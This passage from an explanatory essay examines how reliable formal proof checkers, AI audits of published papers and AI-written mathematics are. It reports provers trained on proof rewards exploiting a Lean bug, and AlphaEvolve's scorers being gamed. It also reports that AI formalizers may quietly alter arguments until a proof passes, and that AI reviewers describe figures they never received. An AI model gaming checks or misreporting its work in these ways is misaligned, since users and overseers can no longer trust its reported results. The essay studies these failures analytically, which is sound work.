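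Provers can also exploit faulty software. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's front end could make a proof look successful even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with rewards for successful proofs, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but this kind of training does reward exploiting loopholes, and AlphaEvolve's scorers were exploited in the same way.

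### Verified software with bugs around it

Software developers face the same problem when they prove a program correct, because the proof covers only the properties somebody stated and the code it is about. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, together with Lean proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

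The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. Its author first removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code was free of bugs and give up. Claude then ran the program on about 105.8 million odd and damaged inputs over about 19 hours, and also examined the code with other tools.

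Testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Alone, this would be only moderate evidence of memory safety, since heavy testing can miss a bug, as it did in FFmpeg. But Claude, without knowing about the proofs, also judged the code to be among the most memory-safe it had analyzed.

Claude found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a file's table of contents. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, and a small malformed file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime could write data beyond the memory reserved for that data, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had the flaw.

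The post compares this with CompCert, a compiler whose optimization stages have been verified. A 2011 study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in those stages. An attacker who knows which parts of a program have been verified can skip them and search the rest, where he needs to find only one bug.

The theorem that decompression recovers the original data is weaker than it seems, because a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it. The lean-zip proofs rule out such a program by also covering the steps of the compression format, but someone had to think to state those theorems too.

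### More checkers, and how independent they are

The most direct protection against a faulty kernel is to check the proof with another one. Lean now comes with nanoda, lean4lean, and two kernels that have proofs of their own correctness, con-leche and con-ron. The Arena listed 36 checkers and variants in late November, including one written in COBOL.

Counting checkers overstates the protection, because some are derived from others. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation", and lean4lean had the Collatz bug. But derivation does not always predict which checkers will share a bug. In August, nanoda, which its author wrote separately, had the bug in the test for propositions, while the developers believe that lean4lean did not.

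Proving a kernel correct is more ambitious. Carneiro has proved parts of his kernel, lean4lean, correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug that has since been fixed. A full proof would rule out an error like the one behind the Collatz disproof, provided that the formal description of Lean's logic is right. Users would still have to trust the program that checked the proof, the compiler and the machine. Running several verified kernels on different systems reduces the need for this trust but can't remove it.

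### Public collections of bad proofs

The Arena also tests whether checkers reject invalid proofs. Its public collection had 97 of these in late November, many of them based on bugs from the summer. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine of the 36 checkers still accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six.

Such a collection of known bugs is very good at preventing them from returning and at stopping new checkers from repeating them. It can't contain a bug that nobody has found, so a perfect score is little evidence of how a checker would fare against an attacker with a new idea. It also gives attackers a list of what used to work. As with PHP, publication leaves anyone whose software is months out of date more exposed, although here updating is easy and has little downside.

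### People reading statements

More kernels and better tests don't help establish that a formal statement matches the intended theorem, so somebody has to read the statement. This is far less work than reading the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a mathematician can check it in a minute.

Other statements need much more reading. For the classification of finite simple groups, reviewers must also check the definitions of the infinite families and the 26 exceptions. A mistake in any of these could change the theorem without causing an error message. New definitions are especially risky when AI writes them, as Buzzard found with Hilbert modular forms. Mathlib's older definitions are safer because people have used them to prove many familiar facts and would probably have noticed if the definitions were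 wrong.

AI can help with the reading, but it raises many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems for which they already knew the answers. It caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. That model is several generations old, and newer ones probably do better. A reviewer who reads only the flagged statements will miss any errors the AI misses, and a prover that searches for the easiest proof is likely to find some of them.

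## Using AI to audit the published literature

Ammanamanchi and colleagues could grade GPT-5.2's alarms because they already knew which of the 92 problems were wrong. Nobody has an answer key like that for the published literature, so a person has to check each alarm before anyone can rely on it.

An AI system can audit a paper by reading it and reporting what looks wrong, as a referee would. It can also formalize the paper's statements and try to prove or refute each one. Reading takes little effort and covers tables and figures as well as proofs, but each reported error rests on an argument that may be mistaken. Formalizing can produce a computer-checked counterexample, but the formalized statement may not match the one in the paper.

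### Reading 2,500 papers about AI

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers chosen at random from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and claims that disagree with a table. Another copy rechecked each reported mistake, discarded apparent false alarms, and marked a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

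The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. About 27 percent of the papers had at least one potentially substantive flag. That share ranged from 23.8 percent at ICLR to 36 percent at TMLR.

To estimate how many flags were correct, the researchers took a random sample of 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag. They checked all 316 flags in these papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. The 316 flags were under 3 percent of the roughly 11,650 in the whole study, and the reviewers had built the checker themselves, but most audits of this kind receive far less checking.

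Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human reviewers considered 86 of them potentially substantive, so about 27 percent of the flags in these papers pointed to a mistake that might matter. Another 17 percent were false alarms. The first share is probably lower in a typical paper, since the researchers sampled only papers that already had a potentially substantive flag.

One paper, for example, gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. It also flagged a theorem that a certain neural network always assigns different representations to different graphs. The proof assumed that if two graphs have the same final representation, their end nodes must match one by one. But the network pools the values from all the end nodes, so the final representation doesn't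 show which node each value came from.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Appendices have grown longer, but the number still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. AI researchers may well be making more mistakes as they rush to meet deadlines. However, nobody tested whether the checker is equally accurate on old and new papers, and a change in how people write papers could also produce more flags.

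### Rivin's scan of arXiv

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports on a scan of many more papers, with much less checking. The papers came from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Rivin's system seems to attempt its own proof of a theorem and compare it with the author's. It then gives a verdict, for example that both are correct, that the paper is incomplete or that both are wrong.

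| Field | Papers | Errors flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

These rows add up to about 49,000 papers, but Rivin elsewhere gives totals of over 37,000 and over 65,000. He also twice gives the error rate for category theory as zero. More importantly, he does not report how many flags anyone checked by hand.

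His published examples are not reassuring. The system flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it rated its own attempt as wrong too. One of the four concerns sums of powers of x. The system offers a sum with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which equals (1 + x)/(1 − x³). It describes the gaps between the exponents as "unbounded", but they are never larger than 2. The sum may still refute some version of what Euler wrote, but the stated reason is false, and a few minutes of checking by hand should have caught the error.

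The differences between fields are also hard to interpret. In category theory, 29 percent of the verdicts were that the paper was incomplete, and the 6.1 percent figure must exclude these. Rivin suggests that results in this field may be easier for an automated system to analyse. The rates may therefore reflect the system's strengths and weaknesses as much as mathematicians' care.

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician in Guadalajara, checked far fewer papers but followed up every flag. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems. This is encouraging, but a checker whose flags were right only 55 percent of the time would still get five out of five about once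 in twenty tries.

### The errors that AI readers miss

Castillo-Ramirez cannot show how many errors the AI missed in the papers it did not flag. To measure this, researchers need papers with known errors, so they usually insert the errors themselves.

Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers. Their checker found 60 percent of the errors on average. It did best on mathematical ones, at 66.7 percent, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 53.8 percent.

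Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower detection rates. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR and left evidence against the errors in each paper. For instance, he changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 in one place and left the correct number in another. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. They found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when also told to cross-check claims. Without that instruction, they caught none of the sentences that reversed a trend shown in the tables. When given only the text, the models described figures they had not received in half of their reviews.

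Both models were well behind the best when Alharbi tested them, so his results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the results do show that what a system is asked to do matters a great deal. An AI system that writes a fluent review may not have checked much, and one asked to look only for errors should find more of them.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than those already in the literature, because a published mistake has got past its authors and usually a referee, while nobody has tried to remove a planted one. Michael Rozynski, commenting on Castillo-Ramirez's post, worries that AI systems will miss errors because they learned from literature that contains them. Another commenter, Daniel Tan, replied that later training, with automated checkers and human reviewers, corrects much of this. Rozynski's worry seems most serious for copied mistakes such as Baker's,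 which appeared in six papers, because they agree with what the model has learned. Tests with newly planted errors can't measure this problem, since those errors contradict what the model has learned.

### Formalizing 28,000 papers

The largest audit by formalization, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, appeared in the first week of December 2026. It is a collection of published mathematics and computer science that AI has rewritten in Lean, with the original statements shown beside the formal ones. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) attributes the usual figure of 27,939 papers to a 5 December count by an outside group, Vibe Math Lab. miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives 25,031. Almost all of the papers are recent, and the sections for earlier centuries are still empty.

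Google's model Gemini 4 did nearly all of the work. It wrote out each paper's definitions and theorems in Lean and tried to prove them. When it could not prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample, and Lean's kernel checked any it found. According to Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, 1,109 papers have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". That is 4 percent of all the papers, 2.1 percent of those in mathematics and 5.9 percent of those in computer science. According to miho, about 75 percent of papers also have a note on wording or some smaller discrepancy.

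Three of the refutations give an idea of what the collection contains:

- A paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, reaches a minimum. Gemini 4 gave a loss that keeps falling towards zero without ever getting there. It then added the missing condition and proved corrected versions of the theorems. This is the same mistake as assuming that 2⁻ˣ has a smallest value.
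- A 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* claimed that certain averages approach 1. In the AI's example their real part stays at one half, so they never get closer to 1 than that. The AI repaired this claim by another method but also reported other problems that it could not repair.
- A 2026 conference paper on computational complexity added a rule to a system for writing proofs and claimed that this made the system more powerful. The AI objected that the new rule already follows from the old ones. It disputed three claims and offered no repair.

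The Bayesian example comes from the Chinese outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), and the other two from miho.

A counterexample that Lean accepts refutes the formal statement, but whether it also refutes the paper depends on the translation. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify the translation. According to the project's documentation, a discrepancy may come from an assumption the author left implicit, a convention of the field or a mistake by the AI. miho adds that the AI may also have worked from an old version of the paper.

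If Gemini 4 mistranslated a sound key result into a false formal statement in just 2 percent of papers, and then refuted that statement, half of the 1,109 flags would be false alarms. The higher flag rate in computer science might mean that its papers contain more errors, or just that their authors leave more unstated.

Some proofs also depend on what the project calls "megatheorems", known results that have no formal proof in the library yet. The AI states them as axioms and lists them in the paper's record. If a megatheorem is stated incorrectly, it could contradict the rest of mathematics, and Lean would then accept a refutation of any theorem. A reader relying on a refutation should therefore check both the statement and the list of axioms.

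An AI formalizer can also miss an error by repairing it without saying so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI told to produce a Lean proof of a theorem may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so its success does not show that the written proof was right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The difference does not matter to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it means that a paper the audit does not flag may still have a broken proof.

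Sometimes the error is in how people quote a theorem. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* concerns a widely cited result about actor–critic learning, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another part judges them. People commonly restate the theorem as a guarantee that learning will converge, leaving out the condition that certain quantities stay bounded. Without that condition, learning can diverge. An AI system called Kairos, which combines formal proof with random tests and simulation, refuted the restated version and checked a corrected one. An audit of only the original source could easily miss this kind of mistake.

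### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of papers contain a serious error, and that a checker catches 60 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound papers. Among 1,000 papers, 50 have a serious error and the checker flags 30 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 950 sound papers, which is about 47. The chance that a flagged paper really has a serious error is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39 percent.

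So about three in five flagged papers are sound, even though the checker wrongly flags only one sound paper in twenty. There are simply many more sound papers for it to be wrong about. The result depends heavily on how common serious errors are:

| Share of papers with a serious error | Same share among flagged papers | Same share among papers without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
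| 33%, as in Bergman's reviews | 86% | 17% |

The same AI checker could be very reliable in one field and mostly wrong in another, depending on how common errors are. Testing it on a collection where half of the papers have errors will overstate its reliability on ordinary literature.

If 5 percent of papers have a serious error, improvements to the checker should first reduce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of sound papers, 76 percent of flagged papers would have a serious error. If it instead caught 90 percent of errors rather than 60, with no change in its false alarm rate, that figure would be only 49 percent, though it would miss fewer errors.

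A 39 percent success rate is excellent for deciding which papers to read. An editor who followed up all 77 or so flagged papers would find 30 with a serious error. Finding as many by picking papers at random would mean examining about 600. Castillo-Ramirez makes a similar point about time. He can verify a concrete counterexample in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But using the flags as public accusations would be unfair to many authors, because about three in five flags are wrong.

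An unflagged paper still has a 2.2 percent chance of containing a serious error, compared with 5 percent for a random paper. A reader would assume a much larger reduction from the words "checked by AI".

### Who acts on the flags

The records in Formal Papers are labeled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted". As 新智元 explains, AI agents have reviewed the work, but nobody has yet contacted the papers' authors. The authors can usually best judge whether a statement matches what they meant, so asking them would be the quickest way to find out how many of the 1,109 flags are right.

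At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about a year of full-time work to check the flags from the 2,500 papers in Bianchi and colleagues' study, and most of the mistakes found would be too small to matter. AI can also help with repairs, and the same study reports that the checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified. But it was told to offer fixes only for clearly safe changes, such as obvious typos and wrong labels, and an invalid proof usually needs more than that.

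A mistake may remain in a published paper even after it is confirmed. Castillo-Ramirez asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check one of his papers, published in 2023, and it found a mistake in the proof of Theorem 17. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. The theorem still seems to be true, but someone who reads only the published version has no way of knowing that the proof is wrong.

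Journals rarely publish corrections, and Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of which mistakes people have reported and whether they have been confirmed or fixed. This would address the worst problem with the current system, which is that each reader has to find the same mistake again. Someone would need to judge disputed reports, or the record would fill up with false alarms. He also suggests that journals run an AI check when a paper is submitted and ask referees to examine any concrete objections. That seems easier to organize, because the referee and the author are already paying attention and the author wants the paper accepted, but it wouldn't help with papers already in print.

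### What attackers can do with an audit

Publishing a list of errors does no harm for most papers, since nobody could profit from a false theorem about averages, for example. In cryptography, however, someone could exploit a published error. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Aletheia, a research assistant from Google DeepMind, caught an error that cryptography experts had missed.

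Formal Papers is open to everyone, and by Noles's figures, roughly 800 of its flagged papers are in computer science. If any of them contains a security theorem that a product relies on, an attacker can read the refutation before the authors hear of it. Researchers who find software flaws usually tell the developers before publishing, but there is no equivalent practice for flawed theorems, partly because it is often unclear who relies on them.

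False alarms are also less of a burden for an attacker than for a defender. In the worked example, an attacker has to examine between two and three flagged papers on average to find one with a serious error, and he can ignore the others. He may have to examine many more to find an error he can exploit, but he can stop once he has one. A defender has to deal with all 77 flagged papers, and the checker misses another 20 with serious errors, which anyone with a better checker can look for later.

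Keeping audits secret would help only a little, because attackers can run their own. Bianchi and colleagues used a model that anyone could pay to use, and current models are better. A more promising approach would be for defenders to start with the few papers that important systems depend on and warn the people responsible before publishing anything.

Governments may also want to see such findings early. Noles cites a Reuters report that the US National Security Agency is considering new rules for AI work on cryptography. The rules could include security clearances for the researchers and give the agency first access to any significant code-breaking results. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not say whom the rules would cover. The agency protects American government communications and also breaks foreign codes, so it would have reasons both to get a flaw fixed and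 to keep it secret.

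## How many errors AI-written references contain

AI systems now also write much of the material that needs auditing. Mathematics is a good place to start counting their errors because people can usually settle whether a proof is correct, whereas they can disagree for years about whether an encyclopedia article is misleading.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, claiming progress on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Those revisions included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix for one outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), so not all of them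 corrected mathematical errors. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces. These classes are a test case for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

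A much simpler, invented example shows how one wrong sign can do this. Suppose a paper needs a real number x and calculates that x² = 9 − 4 = 5. Such a number exists, so the paper uses it. If the correct calculation was x² = 4 − 9 = −5, everything the paper says about x is about a real number that doesn't exist. Two later papers that begin "take the number x constructed earlier" also fail, even if their own reasoning is correct, and a referee who read only those papers would find no mistake.

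Many of OpenAI's manuscripts depend on each other. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each manuscript independently had a 5 percent chance of a fatal error, a result that needed three of them would have a 14 percent chance of failing.

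By 8 October OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). These results are much more reliable than the rest, provided that the formal statements match the intended ones. Nobody had yet confirmed that they do when Leech and colleagues wrote two days later. Some are easy to check. One of the best-known results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released in November implies the same result.

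OpenAI released the other manuscripts with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

The way OpenAI selected the results is another reason for caution about the unformalized ones. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on most of them. Suppose it reported success on just 1 percent of the problems it failed. Without further checking, about 37 of the 372 claimed results, or 10 percent, would be wrong. Formalization would remove only the false results it covered.

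### An error that lasted one day

The sign error lasted about one day, compared with an average of 16 years for the eleven errors by human mathematicians described earlier. Journals take nearly three years on average to retract a paper. OpenAI deserves some credit for the short lifetime of its error, since it set up a public revision history and withdrew the papers quickly. But the comparison is unfair to human authors in several ways.

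More than three dozen mathematicians commented on the release within days, according to Signal Desk, whereas a typical paper gets one or two referees and then a handful of readers. Their attention went first to the famous problems, so a manuscript on an obscure question may have had no careful reader yet.

The observed lifetime was also bound to be short because the manuscripts were recent. Even by early December, no known error in them could have lasted more than two months after publication. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, so OpenAI may have had the error for more than two weeks before publishing it.

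If the 419 manuscripts without a formalized main result were as reliable as the papers George Bergman reviewed, about 140 would contain a serious error and about 55 an incorrect result. The true numbers could be much lower, because AI models can check their own work many times before anyone sees it. They could also be higher, because these problems are harder than those in most papers. Three withdrawals in a day are consistent with either possibility.

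### Errors that other AI reviewers missed

In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that an AI system called OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped develop OSVerify and so has an interest in its success.

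*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, which uses AI agents to check proofs. One agent splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. Another judges, one at a time, whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The idea is that checking a specific suspected error is easier than searching a whole proof for errors. In a test on research problems, the same model scored 0.90 when judging individual suspected errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

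If the eleven preprints had been a random sample, finding a mistake in all of them would suggest that at least three quarters of the manuscripts contained one. But the sample was not random. All eleven claimed progress on central problems, so they were probably longer and harder than most. "Nontrivial" mistakes also include less severe ones than Lamport's "serious" mistakes, and many papers by people probably contain them too. Still, these findings suggest that far more manuscripts contain mistakes than the 17 of 722 (2.4 percent) covered by OpenAI's early withdrawals and revisions.

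Liu also describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. He and his two co-authors ran twelve rounds of AI checks on an early draft, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. None found an error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft, and suggested repairs. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in the earlier checks, so its method probably mattered more than the model's strength.

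If each round had an independent 50 percent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 times. Either each round had only a small chance of catching it, or the rounds tended to miss the same errors. Either way, a statement that twelve AI reviews found no errors would have been much weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounded.

The same pattern occurred with a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture in algebra. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the draft, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. These cases show that a proof can pass several reviews by leading models and still be wrong. They were selected because OSVerify succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often it misses an error.

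### Euclid's 465 propositions

Error rates are easier to measure on a fixed set of theorems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* without seeing Euclid's proofs. The models could use only his definitions, his assumptions and earlier propositions. The researchers mainly studied style, but they also counted proofs with a logical defect. An AI judge checked every proof, and two human experts then reviewed all the proofs it had marked as wrong and a sample of the others.

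| Run | Faulty proofs out of 465 | Rate | Final check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first run | 9 | 1.9% | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second run | 7 | 1.5% | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, third run | 10 | 2.2% | Experts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0% | AI judge |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0% | AI judge |

This is close to a best case for AI, because the propositions are all true and the models' training data almost certainly included many proofs of them. Even so, a textbook containing the proofs from one Opus run would have had seven to ten faulty ones. The newer models seem to do much better, but zero faults in 465 proofs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, and the AI judge may have missed some faults.

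Opus's errors were concentrated in hard propositions. Where it failed, the standard English version of Euclid's proof averaged 755 words, compared with 314 words overall. Four propositions had faulty proofs in two of the three runs, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance if all propositions were equally difficult. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental rather than systematic because no proposition had a faulty proof in all three runs, but the repeated failures suggest this is only partly right. Running a model several times and comparing the answers would therefore catch many errors, but fewer than predicted by a calculation that treats the runs as independent.

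### Correct theorems with wrong explanations

People often learn from an AI-written explanation without using the formal proof behind it, and the explanation can be wrong even when the theorem is right. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model had formalized each argument in Lean, but Sienicki and Sienicki found that one of the written proofs reversed a condition.

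Lean had accepted the formal proof, so the mistake in the written version did not put the theorem in doubt. But a student who learns the method from the written version, or a researcher who adapts it to another problem, may copy the mistake.

Kevin Buzzard encountered a similar error in July 2026 while working on Fermat's Last Theorem. He needed an account of finite flat group schemes, geometric objects that behave in some ways like finite groups, so he gave several classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition together. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recounts that he sent it to the developers of a formalization tool called Logos. They told him that a claim in the exposition was false and gave him an explicit counterexample.

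The AI models had described a standard construction incorrectly. Buzzard, an expert on the subject, had read the document and missed the mistake. He was impressed that the tool had produced a disproof, whereas a human reader might only have said that the argument was hard to follow. The classic papers did not contain the error, so checking only those would not have revealed it.

Buzzard corrected the document, and the mistake did no harm. But he was more careful than most people. He supplied good sources, used two leading models, read the result himself and then had it formalized. Only the formalization caught the mistake, and most AI-written explanations never go through that step.

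### Encyclopedias and everyday answers

Encyclopedia articles are much harder to score than proofs. In the best-known comparison, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without saying which was which. From 42 usable reviews, *Nature* counted 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per article. Eight were serious, four in each encyclopedia. *Britannica* disputed the method, and many of the supposed errors were matters of judgment. Even so, these figures show that an AI-written encyclopedia could contain several mistakes per article and still be no worse than human-written ones.

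Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, which its model Grok had written or adapted from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were usually much longer than Wikipedia's but often closely derived from them. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

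This is evidence of poor sourcing, but it doesn't measure the error rate. An article can cite an unreliable site for a true statement, or cite a good newspaper and misreport it. Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources also reflects its editors' judgments, which xAI set out to challenge. A blind expert review like *Nature*'s would be a better test. It should include obscure articles as well as prominent ones, because few readers will notice a mistake in a minor official's biography, and Grokipedia has far too many articles for its staff to read.

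Errors in an AI system's answers to individual questions are somewhat easier to measure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 percent of all answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

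The 20 percent figure is closer to the share of false answers than the 45 percent figure, which is often cited as that share. Both are out of date, because the broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from free versions of the products, and models have improved a great deal since then. News is also an unusually hard subject, because the right answer may have changed after the model's training ended. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would misstate a boiling point or a well-known theorem.

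### Invented citations in papers and courts

An AI model can also cite a work that doesn't exist. This is among the easiest errors to check, since anyone can search for the title. It is also a useful warning sign, because an author who hasn't looked up a source probably hasn't checked what it supports.

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented citations in papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference for 2025. They appeared in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, or 1 percent. If an average paper has around 50 references, that is about one invented citation in 2,400. The organizers replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Some of the invented references may also have been distorted versions of real ones. But each paper had several referees, and none of them kept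 these citations out. The papers had been submitted in May 2025, so the citations remained in them for about eight months.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the judge that they could not find several of the cases. The judge eventually fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

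The airline's lawyers had a reason to look up every citation, because discrediting one would help their client, whereas a conference referee gains nothing by checking fifty references. The lawyers also gained by announcing the error, unlike a thief who finds a flaw in an encryption standard and benefits from keeping it secret. Opponents in court therefore tend to expose errors sooner.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases. Many involved people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a decision and may lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use.

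The database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. Its growth reflects wider use of AI and more vigilant judges, as well as any change in the models. It also omits invented citations that nobody noticed, or that the other side noticed but the court never mentioned. These omissions are probably most common where the opponent has no lawyer or too little money is at stake to justify much checking.

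Opposing lawyers are best at catching citations to cases that do not exist. It takes more work to notice that a real decision does not support the point it is cited for, and lawyers were overstating what precedents supported long before AI. As models get better at finding real sources, invented citations should become rarer, and a simple search will no longer reveal which authors failed to read what they cite.

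### Who will read it all?

In November 2026 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton objected that mass-produced proofs exhaust human attention. They had made a related argument with Alan Perlis in the 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. The three wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use the result. They expected that nobody would want to read long, tedious proofs of computer programs, so those proofs would never go through this process.

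Each of OpenAI's results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. If a careful referee needs a week per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. If the same number of readers must cover ten times as many papers, each paper gets a tenth of the attention. An error that had a 5 percent chance of being found each year would then have a 0.5 percent chance, and its expected lifetime would rise from 20 years to 200.

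The Association for Human Mathematics, a group founded in September 2026 to defend mathematics as a human activity, made a more political version of this complaint. According to 金融界, the group said mathematicians had not asked for the work, called the simultaneous release of more than 700 documents a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao shared the statement. OpenAI says it took advice from an independent group of experts before the release and will fund workshops to help people understand the results.

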